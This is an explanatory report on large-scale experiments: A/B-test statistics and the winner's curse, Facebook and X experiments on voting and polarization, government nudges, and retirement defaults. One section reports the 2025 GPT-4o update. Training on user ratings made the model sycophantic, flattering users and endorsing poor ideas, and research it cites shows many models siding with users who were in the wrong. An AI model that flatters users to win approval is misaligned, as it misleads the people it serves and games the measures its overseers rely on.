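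The successes are usually small as well. Kohavi and his co-authors have reviewed thousands of tests, and they report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that relative effects are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total. With a success rate of 8%, 20 of those tests succeeded, each raising bookings by about 0.3% on average.

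Before the results were in, Kohavi and colleagues asked 87 practitioners to predict the effect of rounded corners. The median answer was 0.1%, and half of them expected an effect between −0.5% and 0.5%, which was about right. So experts can forecast the typical effect quite well, but they can't pick out the one idea in hundreds that is worth 12%, and much of the money comes from those exceptions.

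### Fat tails at Bing

In *A/B Testing* (2018), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied about 1,505 experiments at Bing, where a typical test lasts a week and covers some 20 million users. The true effects had extremely fat tails, meaning that very large effects, good or bad, were far more common than a bell curve would predict.

A later paper by some of the same economists, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), gives a curve close to the earlier estimates. By that curve, about half of all ideas change Bing's key measure by less than 0.003% in either direction. Even with 20 million users, the standard error is about 0.022%, so Bing can't detect the effects of most ideas. But among the large effects, one ten times as big is only about 20 times as rare, whereas with a bell curve it would practically never happen.

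If most of the gains come from a few huge successes, small tests are enough to find them, so a company should divide its test users among more ideas. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary, and estimated that Bing could run 20% more experiments if it stopped screening out ideas in advance. The screening relied on people's guesses about which ideas would work, and it had nearly eliminated the best idea in Bing's history.

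This is consistent with the warnings about tests that are too small, because even a small test at Bing would have millions of users. A shop with 80 visitors in each group could miss almost any effect.

### Search instead of forecasting

A company that can't predict which idea will work can try many and keep the best. Suppose a health service has 100 versions of a message urging people to book a check-up, and about half of people would book without one. The true effects of the messages average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so some raise bookings and others lower them, but nobody knows which. The service sends each message to 10,000 people and compares their booking rate with that of 10,000 others who receive none.

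The standard error of each comparison is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.71 points. The measured effects therefore have a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and an SD of 1.22 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 SDs above the mean, so the message that appears best will have a measured effect of about 3.1 points. Its expected true effect is about 2 points.

Someone who chose a message blindly would expect an effect of zero. A perfect forecaster would choose the message that really is best, which has an expected effect of 2.5 points. The health service gets four-fifths of the way there without any theory of why people book check-ups and without knowing anything about the recipients. It just needs a lot of them, 2 million in this case:

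| Messages tested | People needed | Measured effect of the apparent best | Its expected true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 2 million | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 20 million | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 4.7 points | 3.1 points |

If the effects follow a bell curve, testing ten times as many messages improves the best result by only about half a point or a little more. If the effects had tails as fat as those at Bing, the best of 1,000 messages would typically be almost six times as good as the best of 100. Whether more searching is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the shape of the tail, which nobody can know before running many tests.

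The search also fails if the messages are too similar. If their true effects had an SD of 0.1 points instead of 1, the apparent best of 100 would still have a measured effect of about 1.8 points, but its expected true effect would be less than 0.04, so nearly all of the apparent gain would be luck. To capture the same share of the possible gain as when the SD was 1, the service would need 100 times as many people, or 200 million. A forecaster, human or AI, who could throw out the weakest ideas beforehand would still save a lot of testing.

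Searching for a better version with A/B tests also requires an outcome that someone can count soon after the change, in people similar to those who will get the winning version. Bookings and clicks qualify, but a website can't wait ten years to see which version left its users better off.

### Why the winner disappoints

Each of the 100 tests is unbiased, but the measured effect of the top-scoring message overstates its true effect by about a point. A message can come first because it is good, because it was lucky in the test, or both, so the health service tends to pick a message that was lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

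The size of the correction depends on how much of the spread in the results is real. If σ² now stands for the variance of the true effects and τ² for the variance due to chance, then, relative to the average, the expected true effect is the measured effect multiplied by σ²/(σ² + τ²). Here that factor is 1/1.5, or two-thirds, which reduces 3.1 points to 2. The formula assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. If their distribution has fat tails instead, modest results need a much larger correction and extreme ones hardly any, because an extreme result is more likely to reflect a real success than an enormous stroke of luck.

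A company can also avoid the problem by measuring the winner again on new people. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) do something similar with old Netflix tests in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. They split the users of each test, choose the winner using one part and measure its effect on the rest.

The winner's curse is worst in very small tests, such as the published 2023 experiment that SeaWorld tried to repeat. In that experiment, rounding a button's corners raised clicks by 55%. It covered 919 visits and recorded 32 clicks on the square version and 53 on the round one. With so few visits, a difference had to exceed about 3.7 percentage points, half of the original click rate, to count as significant. If the true effect was small, any significant result had to be a large overestimate. SeaWorld and two Norwegian shopping sites together tested more than 7 million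 users and found a combined effect of 0.2%, which could be due to chance.

Companies can make this worse through how they reward staff. A team credited with the measured effects of whatever it launches gains by running many noisy tests and launching the ones that look good by chance. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) describes a part of Amazon that began correcting its estimates for luck in 2024. The number of tests fell by about 15%, each test became more precise, and teams seem to have tried bolder ideas. Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%, with less than half as many launches. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the correction may not explain all of the improvement, but another part of the company that kept the old scoring saw no such changes.

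### Counting the wrong thing

None of these precautions helps if a company measures the wrong outcome. Bing wanted a larger share of searches and more revenue from ads. According to Kohavi and Thomke, a test that counted searches and ad clicks would have favored worse search results, because people who don't find what they want search again and click on more ads. They would eventually switch to another search engine, but a short test would end before they did. Bing's managers decided instead to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user.

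Netflix faces the same difficulty with engagement and retention. Chou and colleagues point out that people who watch a lot are more likely to stay subscribed, but a change that makes people watch more won't necessarily make them stay. Engagement is a popular proxy for retention because it responds quickly and can be measured with fewer users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a change to the model's default personality could have a large aggregate effect.

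OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a score component based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery.

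OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report from interviews with employees that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered people extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for this excessive agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and it launched HH despite the unease of a few experts.

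The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

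In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That is fair, but the checking was also flawed, because users' ratings helped both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, even if something else has gone wrong with it.

Later research suggests that, despite the complaints, the A/B test may well have measured correctly what users liked on average. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Afterwards, they were also about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that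 they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants stated these intentions right after a single conversation, and nobody checked what they did later. But every measure OpenAI had used would have favored the sycophantic chatbot. Other companies' models had the same problem. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

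Harm to a few people is even harder to see in an average. Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Nobody knows how many of them would have been ill anyway. To detect an update that raised that rate by a tenth, OpenAI would need about 2.3 million users in each group, and it would have to be counting such cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

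The withdrawal was quick but did not fully undo the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. An A/B test compares a new version only with the current one, so if each update flatters people slightly more than the last, every comparison can look acceptable while the product becomes much more flattering overall.

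OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches based on expert judgment even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering and better at recognising users in distress. Many users disliked it and, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, complained that it had forgotten their rapport. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

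OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people, and some of them protested.

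## Experiments on votes, mood and opinion at Facebook and X

Product tests mostly count clicks, purchases and return visits. Researchers inside and outside the social media companies have used the same method to study whether people vote, how they feel and what they think of their political opponents. People on a social network influence one another, which makes the results harder to interpret than those of a test of button shapes.

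### The turnout message of 2010

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran a voting experiment on every adult American who opened the site. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* that about 60 million people saw a box at the top of their feeds urging them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and photos of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 people saw the box without the photos, and about 613,000 saw no box.

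The photos raised the share of people who clicked the button from 17.96% to 20.04%. To find out who had really voted, Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The box with photos raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. People who saw the box without photos voted at the same rate as those who saw nothing, though the standard error of that comparison was 0.28 points, too large to rule out a small effect.

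Bond and colleagues then tested whether the box also affected the friends of people who saw it. Because users were randomly assigned to see the box or not, the researchers could compare these friends with the friends of people who didn't see it. They counted a user's most frequent contacts as close friends, about ten per person. Each close friend who saw the box with photos raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. Other Facebook friends made no measurable difference to turnout.

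Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population. The second estimate is very uncertain. Even if friends had no influence, chance could have produced an estimate of up to about 200,000 votes in either direction.

Even 60,000 votes can matter, since George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But a message shown to everyone changes the result only if it mobilises more of one side's supporters than the other's.

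Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. They matched 15 million users to voting records. Of these, 96% were assigned to see both the box and stories in their feeds about friends who had voted, while 1%, or about 150,000 people, were assigned to see neither. Turnout was 74.08% in the first group and 73.91% in the second. The difference of 0.17 points is only 1.5 standard errors, because the precision depended mostly on the size of the smaller group. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 removed some of the chance variation and gave an effect of 0.24 points, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.44.

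The 2010 result would have been a fairly good forecast of the 2012 result. Among people who logged in on election day, the estimated effect was about 0.35 percentage points in 2012, against 0.39 in 2010. Jones and colleagues estimated a total of 90,000 votes gained directly and 180,000 through close friends, although they defined close friends more narrowly, as about five per person.

### The mood experiment and consent

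For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' feeds to find out whether people pick up moods from what their friends write. The experiment covered 689,003 people. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) explain that software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

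People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by 0.1 percentage points. That is one word in a thousand, or about one in every 25 status updates of average length. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of similar size. The largest of these effects was 0.02 SDs. (The paper gives the smallest as 0.001, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.01.)

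The experiment measured words, not feelings, and someone may write less cheerfully among gloomy posts without being sadder. The result fits other evidence that the tone of posts spreads. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry.

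The dispute that followed was about consent. The users did not know they were in an experiment. Kramer and colleagues wrote that everyone had accepted Facebook's data policy when opening an account, and that this was informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own purposes.

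In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish and granted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research subjects. But Verma also expressed concern that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The turnout experiment had involved almost 90 times as many people, who took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

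Asking for consent can make a sample less representative, because few people agree. For one of the later experiments, Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million users and got 19,857 participants, about one in 530. The participants were more liberal and more interested in politics than other users. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but only for characteristics they have measured.

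### Changing feeds around the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, let university researchers plan experiments on users who agreed to take part. Meta could not block publication of the results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change over three months.

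Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common worry about echo chambers by reducing the share of posts that 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning from 54% to 36%. Participants saw uncivil language less often, but were more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed noticeably. A third experiment, on reshared posts, also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

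Leaving the platform is a much larger change than reordering the feed. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Six weeks without Facebook reduced political participation by 0.17 standard deviations, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It also reduced their knowledge of recent news by 0.10 standard deviations. Turnout and polarization hardly changed.

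A similar experiment during the French presidential election of 2022 looked at well-being. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines the result with those of earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations.

Small effects are still possible where these experiments found hardly any change. Affective polarization, or hostility towards the other party, has grown in the United States by about 0.021 SDs a year since 1978. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SDs or more, which is nearly six years of that growth. Allcott and colleagues estimated more precisely that leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.03 SDs, with a 95% range from zero to 0.06, or up to three years' growth. For turnout, Allcott and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points, four times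 the direct effect of the 2010 message.

People who left Facebook reported slightly fewer votes for Donald Trump relative to Joe Biden, equivalent to a drop of about 1.2 points in Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants. This would be the researchers' most important result if it were true, but it is also their least certain. It fell just short of the significance threshold they had set in advance.

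### What was the control group seeing?

Meta changed Facebook's ranking while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had found that the ranked feed showed 41% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the months after the election, so the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 41% difference.

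Randomisation could not prevent this problem, because the emergency measures changed the ranked feed, which only the control group used. The comparison was fair for those months, but it did not show how Facebook's ordinary ranking compared with a newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their 24% is uncertain, because they defined untrustworthy sources differently and the dates only partly overlap.

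The criticism affects the findings about what people saw more than those about what they thought, but the timing is a problem for both. In the weeks before a presidential election, Americans hear about politics from many sources, so a change to one of them may matter less than usual. The platforms may also have contributed to polarization earlier, the economist Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led the deactivation study, said in *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

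### Two experiments on X

Researchers can now change what people see on a platform without its cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

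After a week, people who had seen 91% fewer of these posts than their control group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards supporters of the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100. People who had seen 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each result is only about two standard errors from zero, but they are in opposite directions, as expected. Short surveys within the feed also found changes in anger and sadness of 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

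Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term trend in polarization. On Allcott and colleagues' measure, that would be roughly 0.06 standard deviations, half the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the results from X and Facebook need not conflict. The interventions also differed. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including family news. Nobody checked whether the warmer feelings lasted.

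Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's ranking in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed and paid them to keep it for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed before the experiment, so it switched the ranking on for some users and off for others.

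Switching the ranking on moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of users switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

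The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the newest-first feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Users who were new to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had found there. If those accounts explain the difference, the Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues could have found no effect on attitudes from switching the ranking off even if the ranking had changed people's views years earlier. The evidence is not conclusive. Only about 1,200 participants started on the newest-first feed, and they may react differently from other users because they had chosen it themselves.

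### Which outcomes moved

The effects are easier to compare in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Change | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking "I Voted", 2010 | Adding friends' photos to the box | +0.05 |
| Voting, 2012 | Election box and stories about friends | +0.005 |
| Positive words in posts | Hiding some positive posts for a week | −0.02 |
| Political participation, mostly online | Six weeks without Facebook | −0.17 |
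| Well-being | Leaving Facebook, several studies | +0.05 |
| Affective polarization | Six weeks without Facebook | −0.03, not clearly different from zero |
| Use of X | Seven weeks with X's ranking switched on | +0.14 |
| Opinions on policy and current events | The same | +0.12 |
| Party loyalty and affective polarization | The same | 0.00 |

The experiments changed online behavior most easily and attachment to a party hardly at all. Opinions about recent events were in between, perhaps because people had not held them for long. But the interventions differed greatly in strength, and a message seen for a few seconds would be expected to do less than six weeks without Facebook. The effect on voting is the smallest nonzero effect in the table, but the message reached so many people that it directly produced an estimated 90,000 votes.

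The experimenters did not have to predict what any one person would do. Some changes used personal data, such as the names of a user's friends or an estimate of the user's politics, but software applied the same rule to everyone.

### When users affect one another

If the effect of a change spreads from the people who get it to those who don't, an A/B test misses part of that effect. Statisticians call this kind of spread "interference".

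Suppose that a message raises the recipient's chance of voting by d, and that each close friend who receives it adds a further s. If everyone has k close friends and a fraction f of the population receives the message, then

- recipients' chance of voting rises by d + f × k × s,
- everyone else's rises by f × k × s.

The difference between the two groups is d, whatever f is. But sending the message to everyone instead of nobody would raise turnout by d + k × s. With the 2012 estimates, d is 0.24 points, k is 5 and s is 0.10 points, so the full effect is 0.74 points, and comparing the two groups would show about a third of it. With the 2010 estimates, the comparison would show less than a fifth of the full effect.

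Influence can be much stronger between people who live together. *Social networks and voter turnout* cites an experiment in which canvassers spoke to one person in households with two registered voters, and 60% of the effect on turnout passed to the other person.

A test can also overstate an effect when people compete. If a new tool puts one user's posts higher in friends' feeds, other people's posts must move down. In a test on 1% of users, those users would gain many readers, but if everyone had the tool, they would gain very few.

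Experimenters can reduce interference by giving everyone in a town or group of friends the same version. This makes the estimate less precise, because there are far fewer towns or groups than people. Some influence still crosses from one group to another.

Experiments like these cannot show how society as a whole would adapt. Allcott and colleagues warn that if many people left Facebook at once, news organisations might cover different stories and people might get their information in other ways. Piccardi and colleagues changed what 1,256 people read on X, but this gave no one a reason to write differently. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, people who write them to attract readers might write something else, and the effect could be larger than in the experiment.

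### Music Lab

Influence between people can also make a total hard to predict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

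A song's share of the downloads differed more between the eight worlds, where people could see the download counts, than between random groups of people who could not. Popular songs were also more popular in these worlds, and unpopular songs less popular. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a very different group of participants.

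More data about the listeners would not have solved the problem. The eight worlds had the same songs and statistically indistinguishable audiences, and the researchers recorded every download. Salganik and colleagues concluded that predictability has limits "irrespective of how much skill or information one has".

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and every new listener picks one with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. If the first listener picks song A, A has two of the three downloads, so the next listener picks it with a probability of two-thirds. After 10,000 listeners, A's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If each listener had ignored the counts and tossed a coin instead, A's share would very likely be between 49% and 51%. In the first case, even a forecaster who knew the listeners'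 rule could not predict at the start which song would win.

The forecast improves quickly once people start choosing. After 1,000 listeners, A's current share predicts its final share with a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The outcome is easiest to influence at the start. Ten fake downloads for A before anyone arrives would raise its expected final share from 50% to 92%. If they were added after 1,000 listeners, with the songs level, they would raise it only to 50.5%. Someone who acts early may therefore be able to make a song win, even if they couldn't have predicted the winner.

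*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed new visitors the false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order.

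## Reminders, defaults and other government nudges at scale

Facebook's election box was a nudge, meaning a change in how a choice looks or works that predictably shifts behavior without banning any option or changing its price much. Common examples include reminders, simpler forms and default settings. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this meaning in 2008. Britain set up a government team to design nudges in 2010, and the United States did so in 2015. More than 200 such nudge units soon existed worldwide.

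Many academic experiments on nudges had only a few hundred people in each group. An agency that plans to write to a million people needs to know whether to expect effects of the same size.

### Published trials and government trials

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial that two American nudge units ran from 2015 to July 2019. They compared 126 of these with 26 trials from academic journals, leaving out any that offered money or changed a default. In a typical government trial, an agency sent a random group a clearer letter or email, then counted how many people renewed a savings plan, paid a bill or got vaccinated.

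| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,000 | 23.6 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median effect | 4.1 points | 0.5 points |

The average effect was about 0.20 standard deviations in the journals and 0.04 in the government trials. Half of the government nudges gained 0.5 percentage points or less, while a few, such as reminders to pay a sewer bill, did far better. If an agency wrote to a million people, the average nudge would get 14,000 more of them to act, and the median nudge 5,000. A well-written letter costs about as much to send as a bad one, so even the smaller gain may be worth having.

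Most of the gap came from selective publication of academic trials. For the median academic nudge, the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect below 6.3 points. That implies a standard error of 6.3/2.8, or 2.25 points, so a result had to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 1.4 points, as in the government trials, about one trial in eleven would find a significant benefit. If researchers published only those trials, the average published effect would be 5.5 points, about four times the true effect.

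The academic papers show signs of selective publication. In nine of them the best result was between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, just past the threshold for significance, while in only two was it between 0.96 and 1.96. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result, either because journals rejected it or because the researchers never wrote it up. Correcting for this lowers the average effect in the academic papers from 8.7 to 3.9 percentage points, though the corrected estimate is rough, with a standard error of 1.9.

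Differences in the nudges themselves explained most of the remaining gap. In-person delivery, which had larger effects, accounted for 28% of the academic nudges but only 1% of the government ones. Agencies with millions of clients send letters and emails instead. Faculty involvement did not explain the gap, since federal trials with a faculty member on the team had an average effect of only 1.0 points.

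DellaVigna and Linos had the results of all the government trials, successful or not, and the average effect is more than four standard errors from zero. The title of one critical paper, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, cited by Duckworth and Milkman (2022) in *A guide to megastudies*, is therefore too strong for these trials.

An effect found in a sound trial can also shrink because a new population responds differently. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, want researchers to expect and study differences in effects. Social Science Space's *Whither nudge* (2022) concludes that governments should keep testing nudges in their own settings and learn from the failures too.

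People who worked with nudges predicted their effects fairly well. DellaVigna and Linos asked 28 practitioners and 66 academics to guess the average effect in the government trials. The median practitioner guessed 1.95 percentage points, and the median academic guessed 4.0.

### Fifty-three ways to get people to the gym

An agency that knows how well nudges work on average still doesn't know which one to use. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) compared many nudges by testing them at the same time in the same population. Small teams of scientists designed 53 four-week programs of text messages, emails and tiny rewards for 61,293 members of an American gym chain, who had all signed up for a program to build better habits. A control group received nothing further after signing up.

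In *Megastudy scepticism*, Collins (2022) reports that the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. Twenty-four of the programs, or 45%, significantly increased visits, by 0.14 to 0.40 a week (9% to 27%). In the basic version, members planned their workouts, got a text half an hour before each one and earned about 22 cents per visit. CBS News reported that this version raised visits by 9%. The best program added 9 cents for members who came back after missing a planned workout. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reported that most of the programs would cost about 75 cents per person a month to run.

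Only 8% of the programs, about four of the 53, still made a measurable difference after the four weeks ended. The average group had little more than 1,000 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect. Among the programs that worked during the four weeks, Milkman and colleagues found carry-over proportionally similar to that in earlier research. But a gym could not count on one month of messages to increase visits by 27% all year. In a 2026 test, *Digital Nudges Among New Gym Members*, WhatsApp reminders did not increase weekly visits even while they were being sent, although that test may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

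Milkman and colleagues also asked behavioral practitioners, public health academics and laypeople to predict the results. The predictions did not correlate robustly with the results and were "9.1 times too optimistic", according to a passage quoted in Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*. Predicting no effect for every program would have been much more accurate on average.

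Collins accepts that the forecasters greatly overestimated the programs' effects, but thinks it is premature to conclude that they can't tell good programs from bad ones. Each forecaster judged only three programs, and each program got only about five forecasts from practitioners. The results were also too noisy to rank the programs reliably. For example, one program told members that most Americans exercise and that the share is rising, and visits went up by about 24%. Another told them only that most Americans exercise, and visits fell slightly.

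Luck could account for much of the ranking. The smallest significant gain was 0.14 visits, which implies a standard error of about 0.07. If all 53 programs had been equally good, the best and worst would still have differed by about 0.3 visits by chance, compared with the actual difference of 0.43. Some of the winning program's 27% gain is therefore probably luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Experts could not have predicted the part of the ranking that came from luck.

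A larger experiment in 2020 was a fairer test of forecasters. Researchers assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers to receive one of 22 sets of text messages about flu shots, or no messages. Duckworth and Milkman report that all 22 sets raised vaccination. Collins reports that laypeople predicted the average gain about right, and that their forecasts for the different messages correlated at 0.6 with the results. The scientists who designed the messages underestimated the average gain by about a quarter, and their forecasts did not correlate with the results.

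Neither group predicted that the most effective message would be the one telling customers that a flu shot was "waiting for you". Two other studies found that similar wording increased flu and COVID-19 vaccinations.

### Why defaults are so powerful

DellaVigna and Linos left out defaults because they were rare in their sample and too different from the other nudges, but nudging's best-known success is a default. *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an email that calls the research on this default "the crown jewel of the Nudge literature".

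Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k). Employees contribute part of each paycheck, and the employer usually adds a matching contribution. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. Automatic enrollment leaves their options unchanged but enrolls them unless they opt out.

Without automatic enrollment, many people take a long time to join a retirement plan. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* includes one set of figures in which about 55% of employees without automatic enrollment were contributing two months after starting work, and it took 20 months to reach 80%. Automatic enrollment gets most new employees contributing from the start, including those who would have ignored a letter about pensions.

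*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes the economist Choukhmane's model of why people stay with the default in workplace retirement plans. In the model, joining, leaving or changing the contribution is a nuisance that people would pay about $250 to avoid. An employee earning $40,000 might want to save 3% of salary, with the employer adding half as much again. Each month of delay then costs the employee $50 in employer contributions, or nothing if the employee quits before earning the right to keep them. Putting off a $250 nuisance for a month seems reasonable, and it may seem just as reasonable the next month. The same nuisance keeps people in the plan if their employer has already enrolled them, so people can stay in or out without having strong views about retirement.

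This also implies that the effect should shrink with time. Employees who stay longer keep more of their employer's contributions, so more of them decide that signing up is worth the trouble.

### From enrollment to savings

To find out how much more people save in the long run, Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions (auto-escalation) or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to new employees, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

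A simple projection from the first year, as in the early research, gives an average gain of 2.6% of income. The full estimate is 0.6%, or 77% less. For an employee earning $40,000, that means an extra $240 a year instead of $1,040. Automatic enrollment alone added 0.6%, and auto-escalation added another 0.2%, for a total of 0.8%.

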